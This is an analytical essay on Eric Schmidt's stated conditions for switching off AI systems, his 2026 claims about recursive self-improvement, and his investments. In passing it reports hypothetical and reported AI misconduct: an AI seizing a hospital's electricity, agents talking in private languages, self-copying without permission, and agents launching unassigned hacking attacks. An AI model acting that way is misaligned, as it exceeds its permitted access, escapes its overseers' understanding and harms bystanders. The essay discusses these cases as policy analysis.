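The October remarks come closest, at least in tone, to the books' advice on restraint between rivals (caution 3). But in China Daily's account, Schmidt did not name any weapon or kind of research that either country should give up, or any way to check that it had. The earlier deterrence paper, from March 2025, covers limits and inspections.

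## Schmidt's conditions for switching AI off, and what he said in 2026

Schmidt has been more specific about when to switch off individual AI systems than about what rival countries should refuse to build. On at least four occasions up to April 2025, he described a point at which people should switch a system off, or at least consider it. One of those points was recursive self-improvement, which he said in November 2026 was happening.

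### The conditions he named

Schmidt gave a talk at Harvard no later than May 2024, and Nikola posted an extract on the Effective Altruism Forum. He expected computers to start talking to each other some years after AGI, probably in a language people couldn't understand, and their collective intelligence to then rise very rapidly. "We're going to unplug them all," he said. He was less definite about recursive self-improvement. His example was an AI ordered to learn everything, which finds out that it needs electricity, decides it needs more, and takes it from a hospital. Most people in the industry who had thought about this expected "a very serious regulatory response" once self-improvement began, and Schmidt said that made sense to him.

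He gave a similar answer in May 2024 in Noema's *Mapping AI’s Rapid Advance*, an interview with Nathan Gardels. This time the condition was that AI agents communicate and act in ways people do not understand. "That's the limit, in my view," he said. The edited text presents his remedy as a question, "Pull the plug?" In the video, he asked "you know what we should do?" and answered "Pull the plug", according to the automatic subtitles in Trancy's *The Future Of AI, According To Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt*. The subtitles contain errors, but he had used almost the same question and answer at Harvard, so he was probably making a recommendation.

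The "unplug it" answer that circulated as news in September 2026 came from this interview, given more than two years earlier. In Dnevnik.ba's version, taken from The Times of India, Schmidt describes the same thousand-step recipes, agent that studies chemistry, and language that people can't follow.

On 15 December 2024, while promoting *Genesis* on ABC News, he applied the idea to self-improvement. He described people giving computers ever broader goals, until someone tells a computer to learn and do everything. "When the system can self-improve, we need to seriously think about unplugging it," he said. Fox Business' headline, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt calls for 'unplugging' AI systems*, made this sound like a demand. Axios' *Ex-Google CEO warns there's a time to consider "unplugging" AI systems* (2024) was more accurate, as was Fortune (2024), which reported that it would be time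 to "consider turning off the system".

His longest list of conditions comes from a TED talk, transcribed in Coconote's *Eric Schmidt's Insights on AI Development*. He gave the talk in April 2025, the week he testified to Congress, though news reports placed it in May. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had argued at the same conference that laboratories should stop developing AI that acts autonomously. Schmidt called Bengio's concerns legitimate but disagreed with the remedy. He said that if agents invented their own language, the correct response would be to unplug them, because people would not know what the agents were doing. He then listed other points at which he said the industry believes a system should be unplugged.

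| Occasion | Condition | What should happen | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard, by May 2024 | Computers talk in a language people can't understand, and their intelligence rises rapidly | Unplug them all | "We" |
| Harvard, by May 2024 | Recursive self-improvement begins | A very serious regulatory response | Regulators |
| Noema, May 2024 | Agents communicate and act in ways people don't understand | Pull the plug | "We" |
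| ABC News, December 2024 | A system can improve itself | Seriously think about unplugging it | "We", with somebody's hand on the plug |
| TED, April 2025 | Agents invent their own language | Unplug them | Not stated |
| TED, April 2025 | Self-improvement "which you can't control", direct access to weapons, or a system that copies itself elsewhere without permission | Unplug it, in the industry's view | Not stated |

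Schmidt said three times that people should or would switch off machines they can't understand. He was less firm about machines that improve themselves, either asking people to think about switching them off or adding the condition that nobody could control the process.

A private language is only a rough sign of danger, since two agents could plan a cyberattack in plain English. Schmidt partly dealt with this at TED, where he said people must be able to observe what agents do and trace where their output comes from. He would presumably accept agents that used a private language if people could reliably translate it.

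The condition about weapons agrees with the advice in *The Age of AI* on human control of lethal force (caution 1). At TED, Schmidt endorsed the Pentagon's policy on human control of weapons and called it "a line we can't cross". He had not mentioned human control when he spoke to the House Energy and Commerce Committee that week.

### Who would pull the plug

Schmidt's "we" could mean a company, a government or everyone. He told ABC News that governments were not yet doing what was needed to regulate AI, "but they will because they'll have to". Four months later, he described to Congress a light-touch arrangement that gave the government no stated power to act. Under that arrangement, the company that had just built a dangerous system would decide whether to switch it off.

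The company would have strong reasons to leave the system on. In the ABC interview, Schmidt said that AI systems might begin to do their own research within a year or two, and that competitors would then struggle to catch up with the leader. "That's the race," he said, and he thought it crucial that America win. He therefore wanted America to be the first to reach the capability he said should make people think about unplugging a system.

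The two views are compatible, since a country could race to build such a system and then switch it off if it proved dangerous. But the shorter a country's lead, the larger the share of it a pause gives up. Suppose an American company stops for three months to examine a self-improving system. If it is two years ahead of China, as Schmidt estimated in Noema, it gives up an eighth of its lead. If it is six months ahead, it gives up half. A permanent shutdown would give up all of it. Schmidt told ABC News that China had caught up remarkably in the previous six months, which meant the pause he was asking people to consider would give up a much larger share of the American lead.

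It would also be hard to know when to act. Schmidt told Gardels that capabilities would build up month by month, so there would not be one day when everybody realised what had happened. As at Stanford, he proposed having AI check AI, and he wanted private companies to do this because they could hire the right people. Asked on ABC News what he would do as emperor of the world for an hour, he said he would first make sure the West won, and then build a second system to watch the first. A good monitoring system could warn of dangers that people miss when progress is gradual, but someone would still have to act on the warning when the company had most to lose by doing so.

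No one can unplug a model once people around the world have copied its weights. Schmidt worried about this in 2024 and wanted to limit the spread of the more powerful systems. He predicted that the United States and China would each keep a few extremely powerful computers on army bases, surrounded by barbed wire and machine guns. A government could cut the power at its own base, but it would have military reasons not to.

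He proposed two rules for these systems. Under a "no-surprise rule", each country would tell the other before it trained something completely new, much as nuclear powers track and acknowledge missile launches. The countries would also agree on safety measures for powerful training runs, and he cited the four levels of containment that biologists use for dangerous germs. These proposals are more specific than anything in the reports of his October 2026 remarks on China, and they fit the books' advice on talks between rivals (caution 3). But the informal talks he was then holding with the Chinese were mainly about biological and cyber threats. He said "we're not ready to talk to anybody about" the threats from self-improvement because "we don't understand them".

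### Faster releases and a complaint about marketing

By autumn 2026 Schmidt was describing an industry with less time to check its models. In an interview with Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages Norway's oil fund, he said that a leading model took about six months to build and another two to test, and was hopelessly out of date five months after release. The figures come from a summary on the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026). He also said that people were witnessing the birth of a non-human intelligence, and that companies and countries that could not adapt to this speed would be left behind.

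On those figures, a company that cut its testing from two months to one would lead for six months instead of five. Schmidt told ABC News in 2024 that companies were spending a great deal of time on tests, but that fierce competition might lead one of them to skip some. Asked whether the public would know, he replied, "we'll discover it after it occurs." The summary of the Norges Bank interview does not link the shorter cycle to this risk.

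The summary instead focuses on what AI can do for managers. Schmidt described assistants that work inside office messaging systems and let a manager follow what employees are doing in real time, for example to catch someone leaking data to a competitor. Fore (2026), in *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt worked 60-hour weeks*, reported that Schmidt thinks AI could eliminate thousands of "glue people", who coordinate others. At TED he had warned that a well-intentioned engineer could easily build an efficient system that restricts people's freedom, and a manager's assistant that monitors all the staff could be one.

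In November, after elections had shown growing public hostility to AI and its data centres, Schmidt told Axios that the industry did "a terrible job of marketing our benefits". He complained that "we talk about all the negatives without talking the positives", and that people were more likely to focus on the negatives. In TechRadar's *Google's former CEO thinks AI has a marketing problem*, Eric Hal Schwartz replied that millions of people had used ChatGPT and Gemini themselves, and that they could appreciate the benefits and still be unhappy about AI.

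Schwartz's point is good, because advertising helps least with products people already know. Schmidt's complaint also applies to Schmidt himself, who has given reporters some of the most memorable negative remarks, including the advice to pull the plug. But he did not say the dangers were imaginary, and his wish to hear more about the benefits is consistent with *Genesis*. The remark fits less well with his conditions for switching AI off. The serious regulatory response he had predicted at Harvard would need legislators and voters who took the dangers seriously, and they would be less likely to do so if the industry talked less about the dangers.

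### "It's occurring now, this month"

On 29 November 2026, a user of X posted a clip of Schmidt saying that recursive self-improvement was raising AI's intelligence at a rate "so shocking, I can't keep up with it". He added, "It's occurring now, this month." *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (Mark, 2026), an investment blog article, reproduced the post. The post breaks off at the words "This is the moment when the slope", probably a reference to the steepening curve of progress that he often describes. The quoted text does not show whether he thought anyone should switch anything off, or consider it.

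In March 2026, according to The Singju Post, Schmidt described a "San Francisco consensus" that a shift to recursive self-improvement and autonomous agents would come within the next few years. Eight months later, he said that self-improvement had arrived. If he meant the same thing by "self-improvement" both times, he had revised his forecast a great deal.

But he has not used the term consistently. In April 2025 he told an SCSP audience that computers were generating about 10% to 20% of the code in the research programmes of OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and added, "That's called recursive self improvement." By that standard, recursive self-improvement had begun at least a year and a half before the clip. In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he co-wrote, had used the stricter definition, under which the research must be fully autonomous.

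Anthropic's definition is equally strict. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system's ability to design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. "We are not there yet," the company wrote, although its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. The critics also distinguish AI assistance from full autonomy. The physics professor in the headline of Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) used the phrase "the worst idea in the history of humanity" only for full autonomy.

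Two assessments published in November 2026 looked at how much AI was speeding up research. The evaluator METR, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

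These results support Schmidt's claim if he meant that AI is now speeding up its own development, but not in the strict sense, because people at OpenAI were still choosing the tasks and the agents failed at more than half of those in that group. One doubling in speed also doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating, because comparing two periods can't distinguish a single gain from gains that compound. Suppose AI used to advance by one step a year and now advances by two. If the speed-up is a single gain, the next two years will bring two steps each. If each gain speeds up the next by the same factor, they will bring four steps and then eight.

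Schmidt's alarm in the clip was close to what several well-known observers were saying that month, though others disagreed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, described many forecasters revising their dates after METR's report, as well as many sceptics and an argument about what the term should mean. The technologist Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, had made a sceptic's case two months earlier.

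### Whether his own condition has been met

Schmidt said on ABC News in 2024 that people should seriously think about unplugging a system that can improve itself, and in 2026 he said that self-improvement was under way. By his own account, then, the condition he gave on ABC News has been met. But his advice was only to think about unplugging, so a critic would need evidence that he refused to consider switching anything off to show that he had gone back on it.

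The TED wording of the industry's condition is stricter. It requires self-improvement that nobody can control, in which "you don't know what it's learning". Schmidt's remark that he can't keep up is not evidence of this, because he is an investor and author, and the people who run the training could understand a system that he does not. METR's and OpenAI's findings concern the speed of research. Fast research can still be under control, though its speed leaves people less time to notice that they are losing control.

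One report from September 2026 comes closer to the condition Schmidt set in Noema, which was agents cooperating in ways people don't understand. According to Dnevnik.ba, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned of incidents in which autonomous agents had begun to band together on their own initiative and carry out hacking attacks that their engineers had not assigned. It is unclear whether these agents met Schmidt's condition, because the engineers may well have understood the attacks afterwards. But if people understand only afterwards, they can't pull the plug in time.

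Schmidt's loose use of "recursive self-improvement" could also cause trouble abroad. If Chinese officials took the term in the sense of his deterrence paper, he had just publicly announced that American companies were crossing the line that might provoke sabotage. They would probably want better evidence than a clip before acting, but the paper's deterrence scheme depends on a recognisable line, so Schmidt and his co-authors need to describe it the same way each time.

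### The calls to slow down

Amodei called publicly for slower AI development in September 2026, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. Dnevnik.ba reported this in the same article as Schmidt's old advice but did not give Schmidt's opinion of the call, so a reader could easily mistake him for a supporter. His absence from the article's list of supporters is not evidence that he opposed the call. Neither is his earlier opposition to slowing down, because he was responding to different proposals.

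On The Don Lemon Show in December 2024, Schmidt rejected a general slowdown. At TED the following April, he responded to Bengio, who wanted to halt work on autonomous agents, by arguing that "stopping things in a globally competitive market doesn't really work". He wanted the industry to set up guardrails and carry on. *Superintelligence Strategy* had rejected a voluntary moratorium on similar grounds.

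This objection is strongest against a company that stops alone, because its competitors would overtake it. It is weaker against an agreement that all the leading American companies accept, and weaker still if China accepts it too and inspectors can verify compliance. Once Altman and Musk backed Amodei's call, fear of the nearest American competitor was a weaker reason to reject a slowdown than it had been in 2024. Fear of China was still a reason to reject a slowdown that left China out.

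Amodei had said that AI systems were entering a phase of recursive self-improvement, and by the end of November Schmidt was saying much the same. According to Mowshowitz, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, thought AI might take over within 6 to 12 months and wanted a pause until alignment and security were in a much better state. Schmidt could accept that self-improvement had begun and still reject a pause, if he thought that guardrails could keep pace or that China would not stop. At TED he had expected a dangerous standoff over superintelligence in "probably five years" and told the audience, "We have time for this conversation."

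## Schmidt's investments and other explanations for the differences

Schmidt has investments in AI companies, fusion power, rockets and data centres. Some critics suspect that he asks for more energy and lighter rules because he would profit from them. The dates of his investments support this suspicion for a few of his requests, but several of his statements would earn him nothing.

### The charge of self-interest

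The charge goes back to his government work. In *Playing Both Sides*, Winters (2022), a lawyer at the privacy group EPIC, listed Schmidt's stakes in SandboxAQ, an AI and quantum company that came out of Alphabet; Rebellion Defense, which makes AI for the military; and the start-up Abacus.AI. Winters noted that the AI commission Schmidt chaired had recommended large increases in federal AI spending, and argued that Schmidt was shaping policy that would benefit him. The commission had a 38-page disclosure of his financial conflicts, much longer than his colleagues', but EPIC could not obtain any of it.

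CNBC, in an investigation that Newsio reprinted, found that Schmidt made a handful of direct investments in AI start-ups while he chaired the commission. One critic called this "absolutely a conflict of interest". CNBC found no sign that he had broken the law or any ethics rule, and noted that Congress had wanted industry figures on the commission. The heads of Oracle and Amazon Web Services also sat on it. These facts are good evidence against the accusation that Schmidt behaved improperly, but they do little to address the worry that a panel of people who sell AI will advise the government to buy more of it.

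Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China’s AI Industry* makes almost the opposite complaint. It describes his personal and business connections with Chinese AI, and a $17 million investment that his private foundation made in 2019, while he was warning Americans about China. Alarm about China may benefit an investor in American AI, but it probably hurts an investor in Chinese AI. Schmidt is rich enough to have interests on several sides of many questions, so a critic can nearly always find one that fits a given statement. It is more useful to check what he owned when he made each statement.

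### Fusion, rockets and data centres

Schmidt was most open about his investments in fusion, which he mentioned in his opening statement to the House committee in April 2025. When Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, brought up Commonwealth Fusion, a company in her district, he said he had put money into it and also chaired a competitor on the West Coast. He did not name the competitor or give any sums. According to the transcript from the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, he called possible cuts to the national laboratories' fusion work "horrific" and said his own company had hired its people from the labs.

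In his written testimony, Schmidt also asked the government to declare fusion a national priority, which would help both companies. But he told the committee that abundant fusion power would not arrive until 2040 to 2045, an odd thing to volunteer if he was trying to promote his investments. His more urgent request was for gas and renewables immediately. That could hurt his fusion companies, because power plants built now that last 40 years would still be competing with them in the 2060s.

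The case against him is stronger on space. On 10 March 2025, a month before the hearing, he told the staff of Relativity Space, a California rocket maker, that he had taken a controlling stake and would be its chief executive. *Eric Schmidt Joins Relativity Space as C.E.O* (2025) reported this but not how much he had invested. By June 2026 the company was worth roughly $4 billion and had over $2.9 billion in orders, according to Fortune (2026). Its customers include NASA and the US Space Force.

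In the space section of his written testimony, Schmidt asked for "significant federal investment in next-generation space infrastructure" and for policies to help commercial space companies. He did not say there that he ran one, and his biography for the hearing, *Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2025), lists no current business.

This does not show that he broke a rule, because House witnesses use a separate form to disclose organisations they direct or advise that have an interest in the subject. His form for a hearing on China two years earlier, *Witness Disclosure Requirement* (Schmidt, 2023), names SandboxAQ, Rebellion Defense and two other companies, and mentions "numerous investments" without listing them. A legislator who read it would have learned that he had many interests, but not which of his recommendations would make him money.

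TechSpot connected the rocket company with the electricity figures in his testimony, and reported that he appeared to be exploring data centres in orbit. These could run on sunlight without a grid connection. If that is his plan, much of what he asked Congress for would work against it, because faster permits and plentiful power on the ground would make computing in orbit less attractive.

Schmidt's data-centre company, Bolt Data & Energy, came to public attention later. In December 2025 it announced a partnership with Texas Pacific Land, which owns 882,000 acres of West Texas. Bolt had raised $150 million, including $50 million from Texas Pacific Land (Oladimeji, 2025, *Bolt Data Partners with TPL to Develop data Center Campuses*). It plans to start with gas-fired power, build up to one gigawatt and eventually reach ten, adding wind, solar, batteries and nuclear power (Blum, 2026, *Google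 ex-CEO Eric Schmidt jumps into the AI data center business*).

The announcement of Bolt came eight months after Schmidt's testimony. If he was already planning Bolt when he testified, he should have told the committee, but otherwise he can't have been asking for more power on its behalf. He had also been saying since his Stanford talk in April 2024 that AI would run short of electricity, so he may have invested in power because he believed his own forecast.

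Schmidt's opinion of generating electricity next to data centres did change after April 2025, in a direction that suits Bolt, which plans to do this. At the hearing, he first called the arrangement ideal but impossible at the scale AI needed, and later called it "not particularly efficient". As chairman of Bolt, he told Blum that combining the two could be "both efficient and resilient", and in March 2026 he recommended it to the whole industry. New technology or longer waits for grid connections might explain the change, but his ownership of Bolt would too.

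Schmidt also has older financial interests in AI. Anthropic listed him as an investor in its first funding round in 2021. When Darren Soto, a Florida Democrat, mentioned at the hearing that Google's shares had fallen by 27%, Schmidt replied, "Don't remind me of the stock price." His deterrence paper advises bringing drones into the armed forces, which could benefit his drone business.

| Statement | Relevant interest at the time | What the audience could know | Would the policy help it? |
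|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford talk, April 2024 | AI companies, drones | He told the class about the drones | Yes, if more money went into AI |
| Climate remark, autumn 2024 | AI companies | Winters had listed several in 2022 | Yes, by sparing AI a limit on energy |
| Switch-off conditions, 2024–25 | AI companies | As above | No |
| Deterrence paper, March 2025 | AI companies, drones | Both were public | Drones, yes; AI companies would lose their most ambitious research |
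| Testimony on fusion, April 2025 | Two fusion companies | He told the committee | Yes |
| Testimony on space, April 2025 | Relativity Space | In the news, but not in his written testimony | Yes |
| Testimony on power and regulation, April 2025 | AI companies, perhaps plans for Bolt | Bolt was not yet public | Yes for AI companies; for Bolt, a better grid would also help its rivals |
| Article on data centres with their own power, March 2026 | Bolt | Fortune had reported it in January | Yes, directly |
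| Call for cooperation with China, October 2026 | AI companies, possibly some in China | The press had reported his Chinese connections | Unclear |

### What a motive can show

A motive for making a claim makes someone's word weaker evidence for it, but does not make the claim false. Suppose a disinterested engineer has a 90% chance of telling Congress that AI needs far more electricity if that is true, and a 10% chance if it is not. A listener who was 50% sure beforehand should be 90% sure after hearing the engineer say it. If an investor has a 95% chance of saying it when it is true and an 80% chance when it is not, a listener who started at 50% should be only 54% sure after hearing it from the investor.

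In this example, the investor's word is almost no evidence for the claim, but it doesn't lower the listener's confidence below 50%. To go lower, the listener needs evidence about electricity. The International Energy Agency's forecast is such evidence in Schmidt's case, because his figure of 96 gigawatts looks too high beside it. The forecast would be an equally good reason to doubt his figure if he had no investments.

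Whether a faster energy breakthrough is worth more emissions in the meantime is a value judgement, which nobody can check against a forecast. When Schmidt says he would rather bet on AI than constrain it, listeners are partly relying on his judgement, so it is fair to ask how much of the loss he would bear if the bet failed. For example, a rule requiring data centres to use clean power would cost Bolt money from its first gas plant onwards.

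### Grants and positions that cost him money

In February 2025 Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy he founded with his wife, Wendy, announced $10 million for AI safety research. That is a fifteenth of what Bolt raised, and a small amount for a man with many billions. But the money pays researchers to look for faults in AI, which an investor who cared only about fast growth would have little reason to do.

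Philanthropy can also buy influence. Winters, citing Politico, described how an earlier Schmidt charity indirectly paid the salary of an official in the White House science office. That is quite different from funding an academic who finds a way to make a model misbehave, because the academic's work is mostly useful to people who want the model fixed, while an official may be useful to the donor in many ways.

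Some of his policy advice would also cost him money. The changes he suggested to the laws on children's privacy and websites' liability would probably hurt Google, which owns YouTube. In 2026 he and Xu suggested sharing some of the AI industry's profits with citizens. The deterrence paper's proposals would stop companies from handing their research over to machines and leave large data centres open to attack, which a data-centre developer would not want.

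His attacks on tariffs and on the administration's treatment of foreign researchers are weaker evidence of independence, because AI companies also want cheap equipment and skilled immigrants.

### Different audiences

If Schmidt fits his message to his listeners, he should say different things to different audiences at about the same time. This happened in the week of his House testimony, when he stressed human control of weapons at TED but not to the committee. His message to SCSP audiences, by contrast, stayed much the same from 2024 to 2026.

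However, Schmidt has spoken to legislators about more than the race. In *The AI-Enabled Future of U.S. National Security*, a statement for a Senate forum, he recalled an earlier session at which he had talked about both American-led innovation and "appropriate safeguards". His written testimony in 2025 also contained warnings that he left out when he spoke. In one ABC News interview, he raised both the race and the case for unplugging AI.

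The audience therefore seems to affect how much he says about each side. This explains his omissions before Congress well. But the audience doesn't explain how he can hold both views, which he must be able to do if he sometimes expresses both to the same people.

### The influence of his co-authors

Schmidt is often no less cautious when he speaks or writes alone than he is in the books, which weakens the explanation that their cautious passages came from Kissinger and the other co-authors. In his 2024 interview with Noema, he proposed the "no-surprise rule" for training new systems, and he was still warning about loss of control in TIME two years after Kissinger's death. His advice to pull the plug on machines that people can't understand is blunter than any of the books' eight cautions.

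His co-authors may have contributed more of the detail. He did not ask Congress for anything like the international licensing body in *Genesis*. The deterrence paper is his most detailed plan for restraining AI projects, and its first author runs a safety organisation. He wrote his warmer essays on China with Xu. On his own, he seems to have much the same worries but to propose fewer limits.

Schmidt's friendship with Kissinger could support either account. In Blum's profile, Schmidt calls Kissinger "my best friend and mentor". People sometimes put their names to a friend's opinions out of loyalty, and sometimes they come to share them. I think Schmidt more likely came to share Kissinger's opinions, because he kept repeating the warnings after Kissinger died.

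### Leading as a condition of safety

Schmidt may believe that whoever leads in AI decides how safe it will be. In that case, the leading country can take time to test its systems and set standards for others, who have to live with whatever it builds. Someone who believed this would ask for both speed and safeguards and see no conflict between them.

This belief explains more of the record than his audiences or co-authors do. It fits his statement on ABC News, where he put a Western victory first and a system for monitoring AI second, and his preference at TED for guardrails over a halt. It would also explain why he supports talks with China but not a general slowdown, since America can talk without giving up its lead.

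But if a lead matters because it gives the leader time for safety, the leader has to use some of that time. Schmidt should therefore have been most willing to go slowly in the spring of 2024, when he thought America was furthest ahead, yet he advised lengthening the lead then. He did not say in any of these statements how long a lead would be enough.

Schmidt could reply that no system in 2024 was dangerous enough to justify slowing down, and that it made sense for America to save its lead until one was. On that view, America should use its lead to slow down once AI begins to improve itself. He said in November 2026 that this was happening, a month after he estimated that the lead was down to about six months.
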